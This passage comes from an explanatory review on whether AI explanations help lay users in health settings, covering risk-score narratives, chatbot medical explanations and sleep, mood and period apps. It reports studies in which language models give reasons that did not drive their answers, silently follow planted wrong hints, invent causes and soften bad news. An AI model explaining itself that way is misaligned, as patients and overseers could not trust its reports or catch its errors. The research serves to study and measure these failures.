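*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) studied narratives generated from SHAP attributions, using a method that earlier work had found to produce highly rated text. The model predicted a household's weekly electricity use. In one task, readers estimated how large the prediction's error was. They were right 41.7% of the time with the data, the attributions and the model's past performance, and 39.2% when they also had a narrative. The narratives produced no clear gain in any of the five tasks.

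The most informative comparison included narratives about the wrong week. Readers' confidence averaged 3.81 out of 5 without a narrative, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the wrong one, though the increase with the wrong one narrowly missed statistical significance. Accuracy was about the same in all three conditions. Readers seem to have become more confident when given a narrative, largely regardless of what it said.

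In the last task, Lukassen and colleagues corrupted the input data, so that a winter week, for example, appeared to follow weeks of very low consumption. Readers recognised these forecasts as unreliable 30% of the time without narratives and 15% of the time with them. The language models that wrote the narratives described the corrupted figures as if they made sense. A health app could do the same with a false heart rate reading from a loose wristband, giving a sensible-sounding explanation of why it raised the user's risk.

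These experiments used language models in place of human readers, which is a serious weakness because the models may be better or worse than people at ignoring fluent text. Marusich and colleagues' human participants showed a similar pattern of more reliance without more accuracy, but neither study involved health.

### How much to simplify

A lay reader cannot use twenty attributions, so every narrative has to leave some out. In the heart app, the three named features add a net 6 points and the seventeen unnamed ones add 5. The user will naturally assume that the named features explain her score, but they account for only slightly more than half of the increase. One more sentence could tell her that many smaller factors together added 5 points, but it would leave less room for other details. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 told law-school applicants that race and gender had played no part in the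 decision, its narratives mentioned 10.7% of the lesser features, compared with 23.6% when it left that statement out. Medical disclaimers could crowd out explanation in the same way.

Adding causes is harder to defend than omitting them, because it can lead people to believe that something counted against them when the model did not use it. The prompts about Portuguese students stated that the predictive model had not used their health. GPT-4o mini still mentioned health for 27.9% of students in poor health, and in nearly half of these cases it claimed that health affected the outcome. When the researchers changed only the health of other students to "bad" in the prompt, the share of explanations that mentioned health rose from about 2% to 44%.

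Narratives can also soften bad news. All five language models used more positive than negative words on average, even though every text explained an unfavourable result. The count uses a word list from research on product reviews, so it measures tone and cannot show whether any narrative played down a risk. Gentle wording may keep a frightened user reading, but it does harm if "your smoking is one area to look at" replaces the fact that smoking raised her score more than anything else she could change.

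In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) argue that explanations for the public should follow the way people already reason about a subject, rather than start from faithfulness. They interviewed ten people about how they recognise fake product reviews. The interviewees looked for things like personal detail, a consistent story and a believable emotional tone. The researchers then had ChatGPT classify reviews and justify its answers in those terms. For comparison, they used a separate classifier that highlights the words that most influenced its decision.

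In a study, 166 people rated the written explanations above highlighting on every measure. On a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (written explanations much better), the average ratings were 1.33 for satisfaction, 1.31 for understandability and 1.22 for trust. Many participants found the highlighted words arbitrary. This complaint was reasonable, because real and fake reviews use much the same vocabulary, and a faithful list of influential words gives a person little to reason with. The lay people who saw only a SHAP chart of their liver results had a similar problem.

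Naveed and colleagues argue that methods that expose a model's workings often don't make sense to people, but that free text can "over-persuade users without fostering meaningful understanding". They consider faithfulness "neither a necessary nor a sufficient condition for effective sense-making", so they think researchers should judge explanations by whether they help people in practice.

The claim about sufficiency is right, but the study cannot show that faithfulness is unnecessary. The researchers designed the prompt to reproduce users' reasoning, not the classifier's, yet participants favored the written explanations for, among other things, making the AI's decision-making more transparent. The study used only reviews that ChatGPT had classified correctly, so participants never saw a persuasive reason for a wrong answer. Their ratings of satisfaction and understandability were also almost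 perfectly correlated, which suggests that both reflected how much they liked the explanations overall.

In their comments, many participants also treated the explanation as describing both the AI's reasons for its verdict and the qualities of the review itself, without separating the two. Someone using a heart app would probably do the same, and read "your high blood pressure raised your risk" as a statement about both their arteries and the score.

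### When a simplification deceives

Scientists often use what philosophers of science call *idealisations*, deliberate falsehoods that make something easier to understand. For example, physics teachers treat gas molecules as points that do not attract each other. This is untrue, but it helps students learn how pressure depends on temperature. The philosopher Will Fleisher argues that explanations of black-box models can work in the same way, giving real understanding of a model even though they misrepresent it. On this view, Rudin's observation that such explanations are never completely faithful does not count decisively against them.

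Sullivan, whose idea of link uncertainty concerned the connection between a model and the world, accepts that an explanation can be useful even if parts of it are false. But in a 2024 paper she argues that researchers must show that a distortion serves its purpose, and that otherwise the explanation may simply deceive. Physicists, for example, know when the ideal gas model stops being a good guide, such as at high pressure. She finds that leading attribution methods and counterfactual explanations do not yet meet a comparable standard.

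The two positions are closer than they sound, and together they help sort the cases above. Rounding a risk to 19% or leaving out seventeen small features can be a good idealisation if the user knows about it and it would not change what she does. Reversing a sign cannot be a good idealisation, because she wants to learn whether a feature raises or lowers the risk. The remark about alcohol is not one either, because it doesn't omit or simplify anything. A health app could keep the remark by labelling it as general information, such as "Alcohol is one common cause of a high GGT. This app has no information about whether you drink."

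It is hard to ensure that users know the narrative is simplified. Physics students eventually learn that real gases differ from the ideal gas, but a lay user is unlikely ever to see the attributions behind her narrative. An app could let her open them with a tap, although Dwiyanti and colleagues' lay participants would have understood little of them.

### What EU law asks for

Under Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, people can demand a "clear and meaningful" explanation when an organisation makes a decision that significantly affects them, based on certain high-risk AI systems, such as those for credit, education and employment. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. As adopted in 2024, the Act set a start date of 2 August 2026 for this right. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules that define and govern high-risk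 systems, on which Article 86 depends, until December 2027 at the latest. The article would apply if a health insurer used a risk score to set someone's premium, but not if a woman consulted a heart app for herself, because no organisation would have made a decision about her.

The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, contains a similar right for automated decisions. The Court of Justice clarified it on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, in which an Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that such a customer can require an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles *actually applied* to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. The explanation must therefore be both faithful and in plain words. A table of SHAP values would probably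 be too hard to understand, and a fluent narrative would fail if it said a factor had raised her score when it had lowered it.

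## Chatbots explaining their own medical answers

Software can check a narrative about a risk score against the attributions behind it, but a chatbot's explanation of its own medical answer has no attributions to check it against. Researchers have to find out by experiment what the answer depended on. They change the question, see which changes affect the answer, and compare those changes with the reasons the chatbot gave.

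### Measuring what an answer depended on

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) illustrate the idea with a hiring question. They asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 runs and cited skills, personality and age. When they swapped only the candidates' genders, it chose the other candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time, but none of its explanations cited gender.

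Their full method applies the same comparison to every fact in a question:

1. A second language model lists the separate facts in the question, which the researchers call *concepts*, such as the patient's age or blood pressure.
2. It rewrites the question once for each concept, changing or removing that concept and leaving the rest alone.
3. The chatbot answers every version 50 times. The shift in its answers is the concept's *effect*.
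4. The second model reads the explanations and records how often they imply that the concept influenced the answer.
5. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the effects and these citation rates.

The effect compares the share of runs that gave each answer, y, before the change, p(y), and after it, p′(y):

effect = Σ p′(y) · ln( p′(y) / p(y) )

An effect of 0 means that the answers did not shift. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she has had chest pain, that it was mild, that it lasted ten minutes, and that she sometimes has panic attacks. The chatbot tells her to book a routine appointment in 80% of runs and to call an ambulance in the other 20%.

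| Fact removed | Runs that advise a routine appointment | Effect | Explanations that cite the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panic attacks | 30% | 0.6 | 10% |
| Mild pain | 60% | 0.1 | 90% |
| Lasted ten minutes | 67% | 0.05 | 80% |

The average effect is 0.25 and the average citation rate is 0.6. To get the correlation, multiply each fact's distance from the first average by its distance from the second, add up the results, and divide by the overall spread of the two columns:

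r = −0.26 / √(0.185 × 0.38) ≈ −0.98

The lowest possible score is −1. This chatbot mostly cites the facts that mattered least and rarely mentions the one that mattered most. If it had cited the panic attacks in 90% of its explanations and the other two facts rarely, the score would have been close to 1.

### The patient who was alert

Matton and colleagues tried the method on 30 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a collection of US medical licensing exam questions. Each question described a patient. The researchers removed facts but did not replace them, because it is hard to say how much a small change in, for example, a heart measurement should matter.

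| Model | Faithfulness score | 90% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.50 | 0.18 to 0.77 |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 0.05 to 0.65 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.30 | 0.01 to 0.59 |

The intervals are wide and overlap heavily, so the oldest model's lead may be due to chance. Developers have since replaced all three models.

The individual questions are more informative than the averages. In one, a 19-year-old woman with anorexia collapses at cheerleading practice. She has low blood pressure and a slow pulse, and she refuses fluids and meals, but she is alert and oriented. Asked about long-term treatment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually chose cognitive behavioural therapy. When the researchers removed the statement that she was alert and oriented, it usually chose in-patient psychiatric care instead. Her being alert and oriented had an effect of 0.32, three times that of any other fact, but Claude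 never cited it in its explanations. It always cited her blood pressure and pulse, which had an effect of 0.07.

Matton and colleagues point out that being alert may well be a good reason not to admit someone to a psychiatric ward. Claude's explanation left this reason out, and including it would have made the explanation more faithful and more useful to a doctor.

GPT-4o also scored poorly on this question (0.13), but that result is less informative because none of the facts had an effect above 0.04 on its answers. A correlation doesn't depend on the overall size of the effects, so differences too small to matter can still produce a low score.

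### Three commercial chatbots

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 MedQA questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are more recent models that many patients have used, although they too now have successors. Each model had to justify its answer with up to five reasons, each supported by an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then replaced one quotation at a time with a redaction mark and asked the question again.

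In a second test, the researchers showed each model three example questions whose correct answer was always option B, to see whether it would then favour B. In a third, they added a hint that a particular option was correct.

| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to the full questions | 92% | 86% | 89% |
| Correct answers with one cited passage removed | 90% | 78% | 84% |
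| Removals that changed the answer | 10% | 12% | 11% |
| Wrongly chose B after the examples | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| Followed a wrong hint | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Mentioned the wrong hint | 0% | 51% | 0% |

Removing a passage that a model had cited as a reason left its answer unchanged about nine times in ten. Afolabi and colleagues see this as likely evidence that the models often made up their reasons after answering. They add that removals helped more often than they harmed, but they are comparing rates for two very different groups of questions. For ChatGPT-5, 31% of removals corrected the answer among the eight questions it had answered wrongly, while 5% made the answer wrong among the 92 it had answered correctly. Overall, removals did more harm than good for all three models.

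The order of the options made almost no difference, so the explanations had no such influence to leave out. The wrong hints had a large effect, as in the general hint tests described earlier, and cut accuracy to between 13% and 26%. Claude mentioned the hints more often than the other two models did, but it followed them about as often when it mentioned them (80.4%) as when it did not (79.6%). A patient who read an explanation that mentioned the hint would at least know where the answer came from.

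### What doctors and lay people thought

Afolabi and colleagues also gave the three chatbots 30 questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. Five doctors and ten lay people rated the replies from 1 to 5 without knowing which chatbot had written them.

| Average rating | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
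| Doctors: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Doctors: potential harm (lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Lay people: trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Lay people: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

The doctors saw clear differences in accuracy and completeness among the three chatbots' replies, but the lay people trusted all three chatbots about equally. The lay people found Gemini's replies the easiest to understand, although the doctors had rated these the least accurate and complete. ChatGPT's more accurate replies tended to be harder for lay people to follow (a correlation of −0.37).

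Lay people's trust correlated somewhat with medical accuracy for Gemini's replies (0.47), but hardly at all for Claude's (0.12) or ChatGPT's (0.03). It did not correlate statistically significantly with potential harm for any of the three. These figures are tentative, because the researchers calculated 45 correlations from only 30 questions, and about two would look significant by chance. The lay raters were also young (about 25 on average), and all were students or graduates.

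The doctors could judge only whether a reply was logical, accurate and safe, because nobody can tell from reading it what produced the reply. The paper nevertheless presents their ratings partly as a judgement of faithfulness.

### Which cited concepts mattered

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* used a similar removal test on 150 MedQA questions and six models: GPT-4o-mini, GLM-4.7-Flash, MiniMax-M2.5, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and two medical models, MedGemma-27B and OpenBioLLM-8B. Each model answered a question and named the clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers then removed one concept at a time and counted a concept as a real cause if removing it changed the answer.

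By this measure, 23.3% of the cited concepts were real causes.

| Type of concept | Share that changed the answer when removed |
|---|---|
| Anatomy | 31.8% |
| Treatment | 31.1% |
| Diagnostic findings | 26.1% |
| Disease processes | 21.2% |
| Symptoms | 19.2% |

The low figure for symptoms is awkward for health apps, because lay users know about symptoms and will look for them in an explanation.

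The share was also lower when the model's answer was correct (21.2%) than when it was wrong (39.8%), and lower when the model answered consistently. The paper suggests that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and then justify them with plausible medical language. A less worrying possibility is that easy cases usually contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so a model can still be right without one of them. In a hard case, the model may already be close to changing its answer.

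Random variation could produce the same pattern. If a model chooses one answer in nine runs out of ten and another in the tenth, two of its runs will disagree about 18% of the time, even with nothing removed. The models in this study also varied when they answered the same question repeatedly, so some changes after a removal may have been ordinary variation. Matton and colleagues ran each version 50 times, which protects against this much better.

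The paper's worked example, a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect, raises the same doubt. GPT-4o-mini cited five concepts, and the paper counts three as real causes. Two of these three, DiGeorge syndrome and an underactive parathyroid gland, are conclusions the model drew and are not mentioned in the case description, so it is unclear what the researchers could have removed.

Models also gave different explanations when asked the same question several times. The concepts a model cited overlapped by only 3% to 14% on average between its answers, depending on the model. Some of the variation may be different wording for the same idea, but a patient who asks twice may get the same advice with different reasons.

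### When removing a fact changes nothing

These studies all rely on deleting information, which a model can often infer from what remains. In the anorexia question, every explanation from all three models cited the eating disorder, yet removing it had an effect of 0.04 or less. The explanations look unfaithful on this point, but Matton and colleagues suspect that the models inferred the anorexia from the edited question, which still described a young woman who had collapsed, refused meals and insisted that she was fat.

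An example in Afolabi and colleagues' paper has the same problem. A baby boy comes to the doctor with "recurrent bacterial infections". The researchers redacted these words to test whether they mattered, but the next sentence still said that he had been hospitalized several times for bacterial infections.

The removal test can also miss a real reason even when the model doesn't need to infer the missing fact. If a heart tracing and a blood test each point clearly to a heart attack, removing either one will leave the diagnosis unchanged. The removal test would then count both as irrelevant, even though together they determined the diagnosis. Afolabi and colleagues accept that removing one passage at a time gives only a lower bound on how much the reasons mattered.

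In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) edited medical questions by, for example, reversing a finding, changing the patient's age or replacing "mild" with "severe". They tried to separate models that had good grounds to keep their answers from models that had missed the edit, by checking whether the answer changed and whether the model's written working mentioned the new information. Across 11 models that anyone can download, the answer stayed the same and the working did not mention the new information in 72.9% of cases. Xu and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, but could compare only the answers because they did not have these models' working.

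Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and judged that the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of them, so an unchanged answer was usually not evidence of a fault. The stronger evidence is that the model's written reasoning ignored the edit. In one question, Xu and colleagues changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness", and Llama-3.1-8B still wrote about the acute form. They call such reasoning decorative, but a careful reader of this explanation would learn that the model had answered a different question, which is the kind of mistake an explanation should expose.

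Replacing a fact works better than deleting it when the model could infer the missing value. If the pain is listed as lasting two hours, the model has no basis for inferring ten minutes. Matton and colleagues also propose changing several related facts at once. Both methods require someone with medical judgement to decide which new values are realistic and whether they should change the answer.

Deletion makes cited facts look less important than they were, so fewer of the cited reasons were probably irrelevant to the answer than the low percentages in these studies suggest. This weakness does not account for the case of the alert patient, where removing a fact did change the answer and the explanations never cited that fact. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* and the removal test by Afolabi and colleagues could not have found such an omission, because they tested only the facts that the models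 cited.

### Predicting the advice for a changed case

Patients' circumstances change, so a useful explanation should help them anticipate when the advice will change too. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, using questions the public had sent to a Taiwanese health website. For example, a chatbot might explain that it suggests an allergy test because someone has had a runny nose and frequent sneezing for three months. A reader would then expect it to suggest the same test to another person with those symptoms. The researchers wrote new cases that kept the details in the explanation but differed in other ways, and checked whether the chatbot's new advice included the expected suggestions.

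Student annotators without medical training judged the results for GPT-4 Turbo. In its medical advice, only 51% of the expected suggestions appeared when the model reasoned before answering, and 59% when it explained itself afterwards. For news summaries, the figures were 81% and 89%. In a larger automated test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3, they ranged from 46% to 66% for medical advice and from 66% to 93% for news.

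These figures do not show how much the explanations helped, because some suggestions, such as seeing a doctor, are easy to predict without an explanation. Mayne and colleagues accounted for this in the test described earlier and found that explanations did help. However, their questions about heart disease and diabetes were short tables of patient data, which are much simpler than a patient's own account.

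Limpijankit and colleagues think their measure suits medicine less well than news. A chatbot might reasonably tell someone who gets chest pain during exercise to warm up properly and train less hard. If she adds that she has just started taking a high-caffeine supplement, the chatbot should tell her to stop taking it. Her symptoms are the same and the old explanation no longer predicts the advice, but the chatbot was right to change it. The software also broke down only 57% of the medical explanations correctly, and only 52 of the 90 new cases kept all the details they were meant to keep.

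### Does a patient need the model's real reasons?

Suppose that a chatbot's advice is right and every medical statement in its explanation is true, but the model reached the advice some other way. It is not obvious that the patient loses anything. She will act on the advice, and true reasons support it even if the model didn't use them. She can check those reasons by looking them up or asking a pharmacist, which she couldn't do with a diagram of the model's internal activity. Experienced doctors sometimes recognise shingles at a glance and only then list the textbook signs, and few patients would feel cheated. This is close to the view of Herrewijnen and colleagues, who would treat a model's explanation as an argument to assess.

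The comparison between chatbots and doctors has limits. Medical schools assess trainees partly on how they explain their decisions, and *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) notes that these assessments generally assume the explanation is part of the reasoning. Researchers have to test that assumption for language models.

The bigger difficulty is that the patient does not know whether the advice is right, and finding out is one of her main reasons for reading the explanation. She may be able to spot a false reason, whether or not it influenced the model, but she has no way to spot a missing one. The chatbot correctly tells the woman with chest pain that her pain was mild and brief, and concludes that a routine appointment is enough. If it had told her that its advice was based mainly on her panic attacks, she could have replied that this pain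 felt nothing like one.

Unfaithful reasons also make a chatbot harder to correct. If she remembers that the pain was quite bad and says so, the advice may well stay the same, because its reported mildness had little effect on the advice. She could then wrongly conclude that severe chest pain can wait too. And if the chatbot had misread her message, and it was her sister who had the panic attacks, she would probably never find out that the mistake had affected the advice.

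A chatbot that accepts corrections too readily is also dangerous. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) replaced the treatments in evidence from real clinical trials with nonsense words, toxic substances and other implausible alternatives. Leading models overwhelmingly accepted the altered evidence and answered confidently, without caveats. The experiment concerned evidence about treatments, not patients' accounts of themselves, but it suggests that when a chatbot changes its answer after a correction, the change is poor evidence that the correction was true.

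An explanation that is accurate about the world can serve a patient better than a faithful one even when she wants to know what would change the advice, which is when she seems to need faithfulness most. A faithful explanation would tell her only what the chatbot would say next. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) distinguishes between citing the facts that support the current answer and identifying a realistic change that would justify a different one. "Call an ambulance if the pain comes back or spreads to your arm" is of the second kind, and it is sound medical advice even if the chatbot would respond to spreading pain by suggesting a routine appointment.

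In *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) argue that people need ways to test and correct a system more than they need access to its inner reasons. They imagine a clinic that decides which patients with chest pain should see a heart specialist the same day. A patient gets 1 point for an abnormal heart tracing, 1 for a raised level of troponin (a protein that damaged heart muscle releases) and half a point for being over 65, and loses 1 if the pain has a clear cause other than the heart. Patients with 2 or more points get a same-day review. A patient over 65 with an abnormal tracing has 1.5 points while the troponin result is pending, and 2.5 if it comes back raised. Any nurse can see what changed the decision. In the same clinic, a chatbot recommends a same-day review and tells a doctor that a normal troponin result together with a less worrying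 tracing could change its recommendation. When she asks what would happen if only the troponin result changed, it answers that this depends on the overall picture.

The example is invented, and a real chatbot might answer better. A score that is easy to understand can also be wrong, like the pneumonia model's rule about asthma. But as Pafla and colleagues point out, a patient can change one fact and know how the score will change. She can also change a fact and ask a chatbot again, but she has to guess which fact to change, and the new answer may differ for no particular reason.

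How much she loses therefore depends on the advice. If a chatbot tells her not to combine two medicines because they interact dangerously, that fact justifies the advice, and it hardly matters how the model arrived at it. But whether chest pain can wait depends on her own circumstances. She needs to know which ones the chatbot based its answer on, because she is the person most likely to notice if it got one wrong.

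A developer could find out by running Matton and colleagues' test inside the app, but the full version requires many answers. Their medical questions contained about ten concepts each, so collecting 50 answers to every version takes more than 500 answers for a single question. An app could instead test only the one or two facts most likely to mislead the model. For the woman with chest pain, it might report, "When we left out your panic attacks, most answers told you to call an ambulance." The app should then also reconsider its advice, since it suggested a routine appointment on the assumption that this was another panic attack.

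## Sleep, mood and period-tracking apps that explain a user's own data

Apps that track sleep, mood and periods now give a language model the user's own records to answer questions such as why she slept badly on Tuesday. She can't look up the answer in a reference book, as she could with a chatbot's claim about two medicines, and often neither she nor the app has any record of the real cause. A narrative written from a risk score's attributions can at least be checked against those numbers, but these explanations have no correct answer to be compared with.

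### Explaining an unusual day

In *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models' explanations of this kind of data go beyond the evidence. They used three existing datasets (StudentLife, GLOBEM and CollegeExperience) that record US college students' activity, sleep, phone use and self-rated mood. From these they picked 829 unusual days, when a student's activity, sleep or mood was at least one standard deviation (a measure of how much the student's days normally vary) below their recent average.

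Three small models (Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B and OpenAI's GPT-5-nano) explained each day. They received records for that day and the two days before it, in three sets of increasing size. The smallest set covered only activity, sleep and mood. The next added signals such as conversations, calls and screen use. The largest also included the student's classes and deadlines in StudentLife, or location and the university's public calendar in the other two datasets.

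The researchers also compared two prompts. In the *open* prompt, they asked the models what may have contributed to the unusual day, with mild reminders to separate observations from interpretations. In the *bounded* prompt, they required the models to use only the listed evidence, propose no cause the data cannot support, treat missing data as missing, and hedge when the evidence is weak. Each of the three models explained all 829 days with three amounts of evidence and both prompts, which produced 14,922 explanations.

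### Saying more than the data can support

Zhu and colleagues define *epistemic overreach* as implying more in an explanation than the available evidence can justify. They divide it into five parts, shown here with invented examples about a night of five hours' sleep.

| Part | Example of overreach |
|---|---|
| Causal attribution | "Stress at work kept you awake." (The app has no data on stress.) |
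| Missing context | "You had a quiet evening." (The phone was off.) |
| Confidence | "You are clearly a poor sleeper." (The app has three nights of data.) |
| Timing | "Wednesday's late call disturbed your sleep on Tuesday." |
| Diagnosis | "You may be developing burnout." |

The five parts cover 16 yes-or-no questions, and the overreach score is the share answered yes. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered the questions for every explanation, with instructions to consider only the evidence the explaining model had received.

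This score measures whether the app had grounds in the data for its claim, which is about all anyone can check when the true cause is unrecorded. It does not measure accuracy about the world. If a student really was stressed, "stress kept you awake" may be true, but it still overreaches when nothing in the data points to stress. The score also does not measure faithfulness, because it cannot show which figures led the model to write what it did.

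The table gives the average scores for each model, first with the open prompt and then with the bounded one.

| Model | StudentLife | GLOBEM | CollegeExperience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.121 → 0.066 | 0.054 → 0.042 | 0.090 → 0.060 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.170 → 0.148 | 0.155 → 0.127 | 0.137 → 0.128 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.214 → 0.080 | 0.207 → 0.080 | 0.200 → 0.082 |
| All three | 0.168 → 0.098 | 0.139 → 0.083 | 0.142 → 0.090 |

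A score of 0.15 means more than two faults per explanation. Four of the 16 questions concern timing, which the models almost never got wrong. With the open prompt, explanations failed 30% to 39% of the questions about causes, depending on the dataset, and 23% to 26% of those about confidence. Typically, a model described the day correctly and then added stress, fatigue or social withdrawal as the reason.

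The models were partly following the researchers' instructions. Both prompts asked them to explain what may have contributed to the day, and the scoring penalises any factor that the evidence does not support. The test is still fair, because a user who opens an app after a bad night asks for the same thing.

The bounded prompt reduced overreach by roughly 40% overall. It worked very well on GPT-5-nano but hardly at all on Qwen. Llama's overreach score sometimes rose, for example from 0.023 to 0.038 in GLOBEM with the middle amount of evidence, which is about one extra fault in every four explanations. Zhu and colleagues point out that hedged wording such as "could reflect fatigue" still overreaches if nothing in the data indicates fatigue.

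### Why more data did not reliably help

One might expect a model with more evidence to speculate less. The next table compares open-prompt scores with the least and the most evidence.

| Model | StudentLife | GLOBEM | CollegeExperience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.123 → 0.123 | 0.123 → 0.016 | 0.131 → 0.016 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.175 → 0.159 | 0.177 → 0.144 | 0.169 → 0.090 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.211 → 0.223 | 0.193 → 0.215 | 0.194 → 0.200 |

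Extra evidence helped Llama greatly in two datasets but had no effect in the third. With the extra evidence, GPT-5-nano overreached slightly more in all three, even with the bounded prompt. Zhu and colleagues suggest that context supplies material for stories. For example, a Thursday deadline makes it easy to write "you were worried about your deadline", although it does not show that the student was worried. StudentLife, the only dataset with students' own deadlines, had the highest average score.

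If an app developer responds to poor explanations by collecting more data, the explanations may become more convincing without being better supported, and users will have given up more of their privacy.

Some of these low-sleep days may have had no particular cause. If a student's sleep is normally distributed, about one day in six will fall at least one standard deviation below average by chance. A model asked to explain such a day will still try to give a reason. In one GLOBEM case, the data listed 25.67 hours of sleep in a single day and also flagged it as a day of unusually little sleep. The obvious suspicion would have been a faulty record, but GPT-5-nano noted that the figure was unusual and still suggested possible causes for the sleep problem.

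To check the scoring, two of the researchers independently scored 100 explanations. They agreed 75% of the time on whether an explanation contained any overreach. Their scores were strongly correlated (0.817) but differed by 0.091 on average, or about one and a half questions. Zhu and colleagues do not report how closely these scores matched Claude's. Random disagreement would average out over thousands of explanations, but if Claude was consistently too lenient towards cautious wording, for instance, the bounded prompt would look better than it was.

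### One explanation, rewritten

Zhu and colleagues propose that apps separate what they observed, what was missing, what the data weakly suggest and what nobody can conclude from them. One of their CollegeExperience cases shows how this might work. A student rated their mood 4, compared with an average of about 10. They had slept 11 hours, a little more than usual, and there were no activity data. GPT-5-nano's explanation of this day failed 6 of the 16 questions. An explanation with similar faults might read (the wording is invented):

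"Your mood dropped because pressure from your classes has worn you out. Your long sleep shows that your body is trying to recover."

A more careful version would be:

| | Rewritten explanation |
|---|---|
| Observed | "You rated your mood 4 today, and your average is about 10. You slept 11 hours, a little more than usual." |
| Inferred | "Some people sleep longer when they feel low or tired, but you may simply have had time to sleep in." |
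| Unknown | "We have no activity data for today and no record of how your classes are going. We can't tell why your mood was low." |

The rewrite is honest but much less useful to someone who wants to know why she feels bad. Its most definite statement repeats a rating she gave the app herself. The original offered a cause and implied a remedy, such as easing her workload. It might have been right, and it could have prompted her to notice that she was worried about a class. A better compromise might be to add the question "Did anything happen today that might explain it?", since she knows far more about her day than the app does.

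Zhu and colleagues tested no explanations on users, so nobody has shown that users would prefer this version or act more sensibly on it. Their score also doesn't measure usefulness, so a model can get a perfect zero by only repeating the figures, as some of the best-scoring explanations more or less did.

### When a prediction changes the record

Asking the user for the cause works only if her answer is independent of what the app has told her. In *It became a self-fulfilling prophecy*, Zhou, Karaturhan and colleagues (2026) found reasons to doubt that users' answers are independent in apps that track periods and predict related moods and symptoms. They interviewed 14 current and former users, all women aged 25 to 34. The four researchers then used period or menopause apps themselves for eight weeks and kept journals.

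Several of the women felt the predictions affected their mood. One compared the app to a horoscope and said learning she had reached ovulation could "psyche me out", because she expected to feel worse for the next two weeks. Three of the four researchers noticed symptoms or moods after the app had predicted them. One had cramps about an hour after reading that she might. Another repeatedly had headaches, either straight after using the app or later in the day, which made her trust it more. She tried to work out which symptoms she would have had without the predictions, but couldn't.

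Predictions also changed what users recorded. The same researcher meant to log "anxiety" one day, but the app suggested "obsessive thoughts", based on a prediction. She chose that because it was close enough and sounded more neutral. She also tended to log only moods that she suspected were due to her cycle. One interviewee changed the dates of past periods so that the app's predictions would fit her mood better, telling herself that some of the bleeding might have been spotting.

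This can create a pattern where none exists. Suppose a user feels low two days every week, regardless of her cycle, and her app predicts low moods in the week before her period.

| What she does | Low days logged in the week before her period | Low days logged in each other week |
|---|---|---|
| Logs every low day | 2 | 2 |
| Logs all the low days that fit the prediction and half of the others | 2 | 1 |
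| Does the same, and the prediction makes her feel low on one more day | 3 | 1 |

By the last row, her log contains three times as many low days in the week before her period as in any other week. If the app tests its predictions against this log, they will seem to be getting better. The app's own output is shaping the data here, whereas the glucose forecasts went wrong because treatment had shaped their training data.

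### What is left to check against

An explanation of a user's mood is hard to check against the world because the only evidence is usually her own report, which she may have made after reading the prediction. Researchers studying pneumonia could count deaths, which did not depend on what the model had predicted. Zhou and colleagues warn designers against simple notions of "accuracy" and "error" because an inaccurate prediction may become true.

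A prediction that comes true can still have a false explanation. In the last row of the table, the user feels low on the extra day. The prediction "You will feel low this week" is therefore correct, but the explanation "because your period is due" is false, since the prediction caused the low mood. On the days she felt low but didn't log it, the record is wrong. An explanation can still be true or false about the world, but to tell which, the app needs better evidence than a log it has influenced.

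Zhou and colleagues suggest that the app could ask the user to log her mood before showing a prediction, let her describe it in her own words, and list the standard options in the same order every day. They also imagine an app whose predictions gradually fade in and out. A developer could turn that idea into an experiment by hiding predictions on randomly chosen days and comparing the symptoms the user logs with and without them. If her headaches were just as common on days when she hadn't seen the prediction, the prediction was probably not causing them.

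Hiding predictions has a drawback, because users value them most when they feel bad. Four of the women said it helped when the app confirmed there was a reason for how they felt. When the prediction didn't match their mood, they mostly questioned themselves, and only two doubted the prediction. One woman who felt sad when the app predicted she was ovulating wondered whether she was in a depressive phase.

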